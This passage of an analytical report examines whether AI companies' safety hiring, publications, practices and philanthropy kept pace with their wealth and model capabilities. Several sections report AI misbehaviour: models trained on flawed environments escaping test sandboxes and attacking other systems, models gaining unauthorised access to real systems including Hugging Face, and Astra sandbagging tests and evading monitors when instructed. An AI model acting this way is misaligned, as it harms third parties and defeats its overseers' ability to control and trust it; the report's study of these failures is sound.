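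Denain and Hutcheson don't separate safety from other research. Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of both companies' job postings, updated in late November 2026, that could be used to track safety openings by month. This would first require deciding whether jobs such as security engineer and policy adviser count as safety jobs.

Even a careful count of safety job openings would not measure the number of safety staff. Denain and Hutcheson point out that a team with 20 openings could be large and growing or might not exist yet, and that a single advertisement can lead to ten hires or none. Openings also rise with turnover, so a company could appear to be investing more in safety when it was only replacing people who had resigned.

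Jobs that are hard to fill stay open longer, so they make up a larger share of openings than of hires. If a company hires one safety researcher and one salesperson a week, but takes eight weeks to fill each safety job and four to fill each sales job, it will have eight safety openings and four sales openings on a typical day. Research's share of openings can also fall when the company is looking for as many researchers as before. If a company with 100 openings, 18 of them in sales and 10 in research, adds 14 sales jobs, sales rises to 28 percent of openings and research falls below 9 percent.

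In July 2026, Axios found 32 openings at Anthropic for people to prevent misuse, including an analyst for radiological and nuclear harms. Most paid about $250,000 to $300,000. These openings are the most direct evidence that Anthropic was expanding its safety work as its models became more dangerous, but some are better evidence than others of a willingness to pay for safety. Anthropic would probably do some work to prevent financial scams anyway, because it protects the company's reputation and its customers. Hiring a nuclear weapons specialist is stronger evidence because it does much less for sales.

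In 2025, the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours reported in *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* that it had seen fewer safety-relevant openings at OpenAI over the previous year and more at Google DeepMind. 80,000 Hours tries to list only jobs that could lead to a career reducing the largest risks, so its figures depend on its judgement of each role as well as on the companies' hiring. OpenAI was growing quickly at the time, so a shortage of money is a less likely explanation for a fall in its safety openings.

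### Papers and blog posts

More safety staff should eventually produce more safety research, at least some of it public. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, the January 2026 analysis of publication titles, covered 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in an index that Google DeepMind started in 2023. For each title, a Google Gemini model estimated the probability that the work was about safety. The analysis counted a publication as safety research if that probability rounded up to one, then fitted a trend line for each company.

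Safety's share of publications rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. The analysis shows these trends as smooth curves instead of yearly percentages, which is sensible with so few publications. OpenAI averaged about six posts a year, so reclassifying one would change its safety share for a typical year by about 17 percentage points, compared with about 6 points at Anthropic.

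Anthropic's decline is the most surprising result, since the company has the strongest reputation for safety. The analysis suggests that the people who build its products, such as the programming tool Claude Code, may have started to publish more. Anthropic's safety researchers may also have moved more of their posts to the separate alignment blog, which the analysis missed.

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index counts safety papers instead of calculating a share. It extends a list by Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the AI Lab Watch project, and includes work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI. It excludes research on capabilities and on models' factual errors.

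| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic published nearly three times as many safety papers in 2025 as in 2023, but safety's share of its blog posts fell. This could happen if the number of its other publications grew even faster.

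Google DeepMind's number of safety papers fell each year from 2023 to 2025, even though its models improved greatly and its parent is one of the world's richest companies. If each company keeps up its early 2026 pace, Google DeepMind would publish about 17 safety papers this year, so its decline may have ended. Anthropic would publish about 19, slightly fewer than in 2025, and OpenAI 12. These figures give no sign that safety papers are growing nearly as fast as the companies' spending on compute.

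The number of safety papers a company publishes is also a poor guide to the size of its safety staff. OpenAI published nine safety papers in 2025 and had about 200 safety staff soon afterwards. Many of those people presumably tested models, built filters or investigated misuse, work that produces few papers. Z.ai reported 20 to 30 technical safety staff in 2025 and published no safety papers by this count.

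What gets published depends on what managers allow. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* reports, from its author's contacts, that some safety researchers at Google DeepMind found it harder than people elsewhere to get resources or permission to publish. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of research in biology and other sciences, so its safety share looks smaller than that of a company that works only on language models. Neither factor reflects how much safety work it does on Gemini.

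Greater danger could even reduce the number of safety papers. A company that found a new way to make its model help with a biological weapon would have good reason to keep the details secret. Other safety research brings good publicity and helps with recruitment, so a company may be keen to publish it. If safety papers make up a rising share of a company's publications, the company may be doing more safety research, or it may only be publishing more of the research it already does.

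### Departures and dissolved teams

About 14 of OpenAI's roughly 30 safety researchers left during 2024, by Longterm Wiki's count. Three people have headed the company's preparedness work, which involves testing for and guarding against dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to rebuild its lost safety capacity.

In a single week of February 2026, researchers responsible for safety at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly resigned, Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up*. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, warned that "the world is in peril", according to Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026). Zoe Hitzig left OpenAI and wrote in *The New York Times* that advertising in ChatGPT could manipulate users in ways nobody yet has the tools to understand.

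OpenAI also disbanded its Mission Alignment team that week, less than two years after Superalignment ended. It called the change a routine reorganisation, moved the team's members to other work and made their leader, Josh Achiam, its chief futurist.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, left in July as the company merged safety and research under a new vice president, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI had named him as a leader of its safety research in the survey that the Future of Life Institute published the same month.

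These departures are easier to notice than the hiring that may offset them, because newspapers report it when a safety researcher resigns with a warning but seldom when a company hires one. If 10 percent of the 373 people in Olson's count left each year, an unremarkable rate, about three would leave every month. Two public resignations in a week are therefore weak evidence that the number of safety staff is falling. OpenAI's loss of nearly half its researchers in one year is much stronger evidence of a retention problem, although the company apparently had far more safety staff by 2026.

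Some well-known departures have no effect on the number of safety staff. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 over the risk that AI could cause human extinction. His announcement had 159 million views (Newton, 2026, *The AI safety vibe shift*). Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities. His resignation therefore took someone away from capabilities research, though it also shows that a well-paid employee at one of the richest developers didn't think the company was being careful enough.

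Chang (2026) notes in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* that several former OpenAI employees had already joined Anthropic. When a safety researcher makes that move, OpenAI's count falls and Anthropic's rises, but the total stays the same. If the people who care most about safety keep choosing the company they consider most careful, Anthropic could build a large safety staff whether or not its wealth had made it more cautious.

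The seniority of the people who leave may matter more than their number. The Superalignment team had trouble getting compute after it lost Ilya Sutskever, and a merged department could have the same problem if nobody senior argues for safety when managers allocate compute. But safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model may find it easier to change how the company trains it. The number of safety staff wouldn't show which of these happened at OpenAI, and outsiders will find it harder to count the safety staff after the merger.

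## Safety practices as companies and models have grown

The companies with the most capable models rank highest in the fullest public comparison of safety practices, though none does well. These companies have added stronger safeguards as their models have become more dangerous, but they have also weakened their promises to stop if the safeguards fell behind. Their models' capabilities and their rivals' actions explain both changes better than their wealth does.

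### How the safety index works

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. The institute collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The indicators include whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, lets outsiders test them before release and protects whistleblowers. A safety framework is a company's published rules tying dangerous capabilities to tests and safeguards.

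A panel of seven independent experts gave the companies letter grades, each grading the areas they knew best. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them within each area and then across all six areas. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, and Mistral, a French company, came last with 0.33. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

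The experts had to judge conduct largely from what companies publish. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and that poor disclosure is hard to tell apart from poor practice. A careful company that published little would get a low grade, and a large company can afford to hire people to write long documents.

### Does the ranking follow capability or wealth?

The table sorts the nine companies into rough groups, with 1 the highest, because an exact order would change with every new model and every move in share prices. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are in the top group for capability, and Mistral and DeepSeek are in the bottom one. DeepSeek had no model near the frontier when the institute chose its companies in April, though it released a stronger model soon afterwards.

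The wealth groups are based on the value of each company or its parent. Meta, Google's parent Alphabet, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, are each worth roughly a trillion dollars or more. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to sell shares at about that value (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Alibaba is worth hundreds of billions, and the other three companies are worth less.

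| Company | Index score | Capability group | Wealth group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 2 | 1 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 2 | 3 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 2 | 2 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 3 | 3 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 3 | 3 |

When companies are grouped by capability, the company in the higher group has the better score in all 26 pairs drawn from different groups, and this still holds if DeepSeek is moved up a group. When they are grouped by wealth, it holds in 20 of 23 pairs. In the three exceptions, xAI scored below both Alibaba and Z.ai, and Alibaba scored 0.01 below the much poorer Z.ai. Meta is as rich as the leaders, but its score is well below theirs and closer to those of companies with similar models.

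Capability therefore fits the scores only slightly better than wealth does. Without xAI, wealth would fit in 18 of 19 pairs, so most of the difference depends on one company. Nationality fits about as well as wealth, since the American company scores better in 18 of the 20 pairs of one American and one foreign company. If scores were unrelated to capability, the three most capable companies would have only a 1 in 84 chance of getting the three best scores. The link between capability and scores is probably real, but nine companies are too few to establish what causes it.

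The result for wealth also depends on how wealth is measured. Google's parent and Meta make large profits from advertising, while OpenAI lost about $21 billion on its operations in 2025. OpenAI has the second-best score but would rank near the bottom by profit.

Safety scores also track capability partly because a company whose models can't yet break into secure computers has little reason to build safeguards against that, which leaves the experts less to reward. But this doesn't excuse the lowest scores. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral have published no safety framework, although Anthropic published one in September 2023, when its models were much weaker than theirs are now.

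### Changes in the scores

The previous edition of the index, from December 2025, covered eight of the same companies. Over the next six months or so, Meta's grade rose from D to D+. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba kept their grades, and the other four companies' grades fell.

OpenAI's drop from C+ to C means little, because its score was 0.02 points below the C+ cutoff, and one passage in the index still gives it a C+. xAI and DeepSeek fell much further, from D to F. A D requires a score of at least 1.0, so xAI must have lost at least 0.35 points and DeepSeek at least 0.53.

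The institute kept 35 indicators from the earlier edition and added two on current harms, covering serious incidents and military use. These additions can't explain such large declines, because even if they had lowered a company's grade for current harms by a whole letter, its overall score would have fallen by only about 0.17. The panel also gained a member, and for the first time xAI didn't return the institute's survey.

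The experts grade against absolute standards, and their idea of good practice may become stricter as models get more dangerous. A company could then do more than before and still get a lower grade. This makes the index a poor measure of how much companies do, but brings it closer to measuring whether they do enough. If the grades are read that way, none of the leading three companies came closer to doing enough while their models improved greatly.

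Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index covers a longer period but measures only how much companies disclose about their models, including training data, computing and effects on users. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Part of the rise probably came from a change of method, because in 2024 companies sent Stanford information they had not previously published. In 2025 Stanford revised the indicators and graded some secretive companies for the first time, which probably accounts for part of the fall. Still, the scores don't show that companies became steadily more open as they got richer. IBM, which doesn't compete at the frontier, scored 95 in 2025, and xAI scored 14.

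### Safeguards that came with dangerous capabilities

Companies' own records show more clearly what prompted each new safeguard. Anthropic's first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, defined AI Safety Levels, each a set of protections that the company had to have ready before its models became dangerous enough to need them. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which rates dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. The table shows the main steps since then.

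| Date | Capability | Response |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's models might help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | Filters on requests and answers, and stronger security |
| February 2026 | OpenAI treats a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time | Cyber safeguards that OpenAI strengthened with each later model |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos Preview finds unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and writes programs to exploit them | No public release, and a new review before wide use inside the company |
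| August 2026 | OpenAI's Astra might attack well-protected systems without human help | Stricter isolation, wider monitoring and a delayed release |

Anthropic (2026) says that the need to comply with its own policy pushed it to develop better filters, and that it did so at a reasonable cost. Anthropic couldn't prove that its models were dangerous enough to need the protections, but it added them as a precaution.

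The restrictions on Mythos are the strongest evidence that a company will give up sales because of danger. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5, a later model without cyber safeguards, was too risky to release publicly. It gave selected partners access to Mythos 5 and sold the public Fable 5, a version with safeguards. On the strict count, withholding a finished model is clearly a safety cost.

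Anthropic's policy didn't require this restriction on its most dangerous model, because the policy didn't cover cyber risks. Cyber operations had never been a formal category in it, only a capability that the company was assessing. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company removed the references to cyber operations when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, two months before Mythos Preview.

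Mythos also led Anthropic to divert staff from product work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how its security team had the whole company work on strengthening its defences in April. About 150 product engineers, around 7 percent of the roughly 2,000 people Anthropic employed in February, moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped work on most new features. As with other security work, only part of this effort counts as safety investment.

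In the same month, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. These environments are practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and error, and a badly designed one can teach it to cheat. Anthropic had been creating environments faster than it could check them, and it found problems in more than 10 percent of those in use. To study the effects of such flaws, it trained a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree.

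The training environments are a clear case of growth weakening a safeguard. Anthropic could afford to produce far more tasks, and for a time its checks didn't keep up. The freeze helped, but Anthropic admits that human reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings and that some flawed tasks still got through.

### Are the new safeguards adequate?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with much stronger protections than its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a test of jailbreaks, attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help with hacking, while Sol refused 59 percent. The share that got through therefore fell from 41 percent to 8.5 percent, about a fifth as much. If a successful jailbreak of Astra could do more than five times as much damage as one of Sol, and people tried as often, the expected harm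 from jailbreaks would still have risen.

OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack the surrounding security systems when given very hard hacking tasks. Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But monitoring became less effective even as OpenAI relied on it more. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol because it has more control over the written reasoning that the monitors read. When researchers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage.

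Monitoring also requires substantial computing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the amount at roughly 20 percent of the computing used to run the monitored models. At that rate, a company that monitored 30 percent of its research computing would use another 6 percent for monitoring alone. Anthropic devoted about the same share to all safety work, according to its July estimate.

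Serious incidents exposed gaps in both companies' safety practices. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. Anthropic then found three cases in which its own models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, but it hadn't applied them in that test. Anthropic's incidents happened in tests run by outside partners, which its security drive had missed. Both companies turned off cyber safeguards for such tests to measure what the models could do, so the tests needed especially strong containment, but their containment was weak.

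### Promises to stop

The original Responsible Scaling Policy implied that Anthropic would stop training and releasing models if it couldn't make them safe enough. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Stronger measures, such as security that could stop a hostile government from stealing a model, appear only as recommendations for the industry.

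Anthropic now commits to delaying a highly capable model while it clearly has a significant lead, or if all its serious competitors have shown that their models are safe and it has not yet matched them. These conditions closely resemble the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. Neither condition depends on how much money the company has.

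Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if it stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It also says that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had acted slowly, and that no company could meet some of the higher security standards alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive objecting to unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

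Williams and Freund add that the old policy discouraged the company from being honest about whether a model was dangerous, because declaring it dangerous would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause.

Critics replied that Anthropic had broken its word. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have thought the policy was a binding promise to pause, though the company had always been free to revise it. In the comments on his post, one person recalled many conversations in which Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding, and another argued that people had made career decisions based on the promise. Critics objected that a company that can change a commitment whenever it likes hasn't committed to anything. Karnofsky answered that he had always seen such policies mainly as a route to regulation, and had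 written about escape clauses before.

From its second version onwards, the old policy had a footnote allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability without equivalent ones. This weakens the critics' case, because the promise was never unconditional. It also weakens Anthropic's case, because the company could have kept the promise and still responded to a reckless rival. Williams and Freund explain that the old policy started from strong safeguards that Anthropic could relax, while the new one starts from weaker safeguards that it may strengthen if others do too.

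Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the rewrite more favourably. It didn't weaken any protection already in use, and it requires public risk reports every three to six months, including on some models Anthropic uses only internally. They prefer an honest account of what the company will do to a promise it probably wouldn't keep. They also suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum budget or number of staff for its safety goals. Such a promise would have directly tested whether its safety effort grew with its wealth.

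Three other revisions to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also reduced what the company had to do as its models improved, though each may be reasonable. In May 2025, the month it activated its stronger security standard, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer had to protect against skilled thieves among its own staff, on the grounds that the main dangers of the models it covered didn't depend on theft. In 2026 it dropped a threshold that a model would have crossed by fully automating the work of a junior researcher, and kept a much higher one. In July it clarified that a model wouldn't cross the remaining threshold if AI merely made up for a slowdown in other sources of progress, according to the policy's change log.

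Other developers have moved in the same direction. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that overall risk wouldn't rise meaningfully. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their promises to pause. One of its experts argued that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry, although OpenAI's clause came ten months before that retreat.

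### The pauses of August 2026

Six months after Anthropic dropped its promise, both companies paused some of their training. News reports linked OpenAI's pause to its framework, though OpenAI's own documents give a more complicated account. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had found Astra to be a Critical cybersecurity risk, and that the framework therefore committed it to pausing development.

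On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) only that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability. It paused the work on Astra that didn't yet meet its new security rules. On 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models and said its largest planned training run was still on hold. It resumed that run on 28 August. It did not announce that Astra met the Critical threshold until 1 September, two days before it released the model.

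OpenAI paused training before it gave Astra the formal rating, but it never stopped all work on the model. It attributed the slowdown to both the Hugging Face breach and the early signs about Astra. In the September document, it described the two-week pause as coming after the breach, which did not involve Astra. The pause was therefore not simply an application of the framework as written.

According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026), the framework also required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model only until it had "specified" suitable safeguards and security standards. Taken literally, this allowed the company to resume once it had written them down, even if they were not yet working. OpenAI did more than that, moving work to isolated systems and expanding its monitoring before restarting the large run.

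In mid-August, Anthropic maintained that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, it revealed that it had paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, as well as some cyber tests. Anthropic had therefore acted much like the company that had promised to pause. It had made no such promise itself, though it had noted in its policy since April that it might consider pausing in cases the written commitments didn't cover.

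These pauses are good evidence that serious incidents can make companies slow down, even shortly before going public, but weaker evidence of a lasting change. Both were short and partial, and because the two leading rivals slowed at about the same time, neither risked falling far behind the other. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

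### Time for testing

Companies seldom publish how long they give testers before a release. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had allowed less than a week for safety checks on a forthcoming model, much less time than it had allowed for earlier models. In its framework from the same month, OpenAI relied more on automated tests, which it expected to keep up with faster releases.

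Astra seems to have received more time. OpenAI released it 27 days after first warning about its abilities, and the UK's AI Security Institute tested it before release. But a single, unusually dangerous model isn't enough to show a trend, and the institute reportedly had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out.

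Testing before release also comes too late for some dangers. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external testing had finished only after a period of wide use inside the company. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before its staff could use Mythos Preview widely as an agent. But according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use. The same testing period reveals less about models as they work for longer on their own. A day is long enough to ask a chatbot thousands of questions, but too short to watch many agents carry out tasks that each take most of a day.

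Some safety tests take too long to keep up with new models. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of whether its models help people do dangerous biological work. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish. The Future of Life Institute found that no company had run a trial of this kind on the flagship models the institute graded. More money could pay for more trials, but it can't shorten the time cells take to grow.

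### What depends on capability and what on wealth

The filters against biological weapons, the restrictions on Mythos and the monitoring of Astra all followed a change in what a model could do. OpenAI explicitly ties its new monitoring to capability, requiring it for training and tests that involve tools on any model at least as capable as Sol. Nothing comparable ties a safeguard to revenue or cash.

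Some of these measures still depend on a company's finances. A developer running out of cash would find it much harder to absorb a 20 percent increase in computing costs or go a month without new features.

Almost any developer could afford other good practices, such as publishing a safety framework or a whistleblower policy. Yet only five of the nine companies have a safety framework, and only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblower policy. Anthropic wrote its framework when it was a much smaller company. xAI's parent is far richer than Anthropic was then, but the Future of Life Institute's experts found that xAI's framework doesn't establish who has the authority to stop a release.

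## Safety funding from foundations and governments

Charitable funding for AI safety grew from about $9 million in 2017 to probably well over $1 billion in 2026. Most of this money came from people who got rich from earlier technology, such as Facebook. The owners of AI companies have promised far larger sums, but by late 2026 they had paid out only a small part, and much of that went to causes other than safety.

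### How much donors give

In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, McAleese added up grants from funders' records and arrived at a total of $111.2 million for 2024. The total covers work on the dangers of advanced AI, such as extinction, and excludes work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and jobs. Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supplied $63.6 million. Most of the rest came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn finances ($13.2 million), the US National Science Foundation ($10 million) and OpenAI ($9.9 million).

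A later digest, *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), lists eleven funders. Its figures add up to about $554 million for 2025 and $1.78 billion for 2026. Many of these figures are guesses, and the totals include some money twice because funders also give to one another.

| Year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About $9 million | All AI safety spending, counted as far as possible when the work took place |
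| 2019 | About $40 million | Money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to give where it does the most good |
| 2024 | $111 million | Grants that McAleese found or estimated, including some from government and OpenAI |
| 2025 | $554 million | Eleven funders, by their own figures or outside guesses |
| 2026 | $1,780 million | Forecasts for nine of the same eleven funders |

McAleese attributes the first figure to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* and the second to 80,000 Hours.

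Much of the jump between 2024 and 2025 comes from the change of method. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024. That is more than two and a half times McAleese's figure. McAleese's list also omits Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to rich donors, which directed up to about $30 million that year. Both corrections bring the 2024 total to about $245 million. Coefficient's own figure for 2025 is $351 million, not the $400 million in the bulletin, which lowers the 2025 total to about $505 million. On these corrected totals, funding roughly doubled in 2025 rather than rising fivefold.

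Foundation funding for AI safety may hardly have grown in 2024. By McAleese's count, Open Philanthropy, Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund and the smaller Long-Term Future Fund together gave about $80 million in 2023 and about $81 million in 2024. Open Philanthropy gave more in 2024, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave less than half as much as in 2023.

Coefficient expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. It committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025. The forecasts for other funders are less well supported. Longview's forecast of $350 million, for instance, assumes that the second half of the year will match the first. All these figures are commitments, and a grant can take several years to pay out.

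Coefficient Giving attributes the increase to the speed at which AI is advancing, and its main donors made their money before the AI boom, so the increase looks more like a response to danger than a result of growing wealth. However, new donors are joining. Coefficient reports in its annual letter that in 2025 it directed over $200 million across all its causes from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, more than double the previous year's amount.

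### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, owes nearly all its wealth to AI. According to EconoTimes, its shares and rights to shares in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. It gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.025 percent of their value. The money went to more than 200 nonprofits, mostly for community work, and EconoTimes lists no AI safety grants from the foundation that year.

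Before announcing its 2025 grants, the foundation had promised $25 billion for two programmes, one on health and one on what it calls AI resilience. It hasn't published how it will divide the money between them, and Newsday noted that the foundation hadn't said how quickly it would pay.

| Stage | Amount | Share of the $167 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Promised for health and AI resilience | $25 billion | 15% |
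| Approved for all causes in the eight months to December 2026 | $1 billion | 0.6% |
| Paid out of the approved $1 billion | Several hundred million dollars | Less than 0.6% |
| AI resilience grants in preparation in mid-2026 | More than $130 million | About 0.08% |

The second and third rows come from TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* (2026), a brief Chinese news report on the foundation's tax filing. The last row comes from Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the resilience programme.

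The foundation's other announcements limit how much of the $1 billion could be for AI resilience. It announced $100 million for life sciences in April, more than $125 million for health data in September (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026) and $50 million for community groups in October (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). If all of these belong to the $1 billion, AI resilience received between $130 million and about $725 million, assuming the grants in preparation went ahead.

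Even AI resilience is much broader than safety in the strict sense. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba divides it into protection against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity for poorly funded institutions, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. He writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, but that the foundation now considers alignment only one part of the problem. For example, a grant for detecting new viruses could save many lives without making any model easier to control.

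The foundation also has a reason not to want OpenAI to slow down, since that would probably make the company worth less. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), written by critics of the company, points out that nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. One of the other two is Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who joined in September 2026.

### What the companies give directly

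OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research that the UK's AI Security Institute created. That is about a fifth of the fund's total of more than £27 million. Projects typically get between £50,000 and £1 million. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains that the gift pays for projects that experts had already reviewed and doesn't change how the fund chooses them.

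The gift was slightly smaller than the $10 million in grants OpenAI announced for outside safety research in December 2023, when it was much poorer. At its planned 2026 rate, OpenAI would spend $7.5 million on compute in about 80 minutes. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also set up a joint AI Safety Fund in late 2023. It raised just over $10 million with help from several philanthropies, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

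OpenAI made a much larger promise in September 2026, as it released Astra. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes a programme of AI tools, training and technical help for organisations that run essential services, starting in the United States. The programme will cost OpenAI well under $1 billion if the company values its own tools at the price customers pay, and it may also win customers. Still, it addresses a danger that OpenAI's models increase, and OpenAI announced it only after those models had become very good at hacking.

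### The Anthropic pledges

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. In January 2026, Fortune cited an estimate that each founder was worth $3.7 billion, which would make the pledge worth about $21 billion. The company's value has risen steeply since then. The table scales the founders' stakes in proportion to that rise, which overstates their value if the company has issued many new shares since the estimate.

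| Value of Anthropic | Value of the founders' pledge |
|---|---|
| $183 billion, before the January 2026 funding talks | $21 billion |
| $965 billion, in June 2026 | $109 billion |
| $2,000 billion, the reported target for its stock-market listing | $226 billion |

If the founders gave 1 percent of the last amount to AI safety each year, their annual giving would exceed the total that the bulletin's funders expect to give in 2026. But the pledge covers charity in general. Dario Amodei has written about the danger of extreme concentrations of wealth, and the founders could reasonably spend most of the money on poverty or disease.

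Other employees have pledged shares, and Anthropic has promised to match their gifts. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, investors have struggled to find employees willing to sell, because many of them think the company will be worth much more. Waiting could make their gifts much larger, but it would also delay the money, possibly until after the most dangerous models arrive, and the shares could lose their value in the meantime.

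Safety organisations have experienced such a loss before. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed a charitable fund that gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022, by McAleese's estimate. FTX went bankrupt that November, and many recipients of later grants had to return the money.

Pledges of shares also mean that a company's caution could reduce charitable funding. Fortune reports that Anthropic asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. In that case the charitable money would disappear too. An employee who plans to give millions to safety research therefore has an unselfish reason to want the company to keep growing, even when slowing down would be safer.

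### Government institutes

In April 2023, the British government announced £100 million (about $125 million) for a taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute and later the AI Security Institute. This was more than all the grants McAleese counted for 2024, though the government meant it to last longer than a year. Congress set aside much less, up to $10 million in 2024, for the American equivalent, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These starting sums don't show whether either institute's funding has kept up with AI since.

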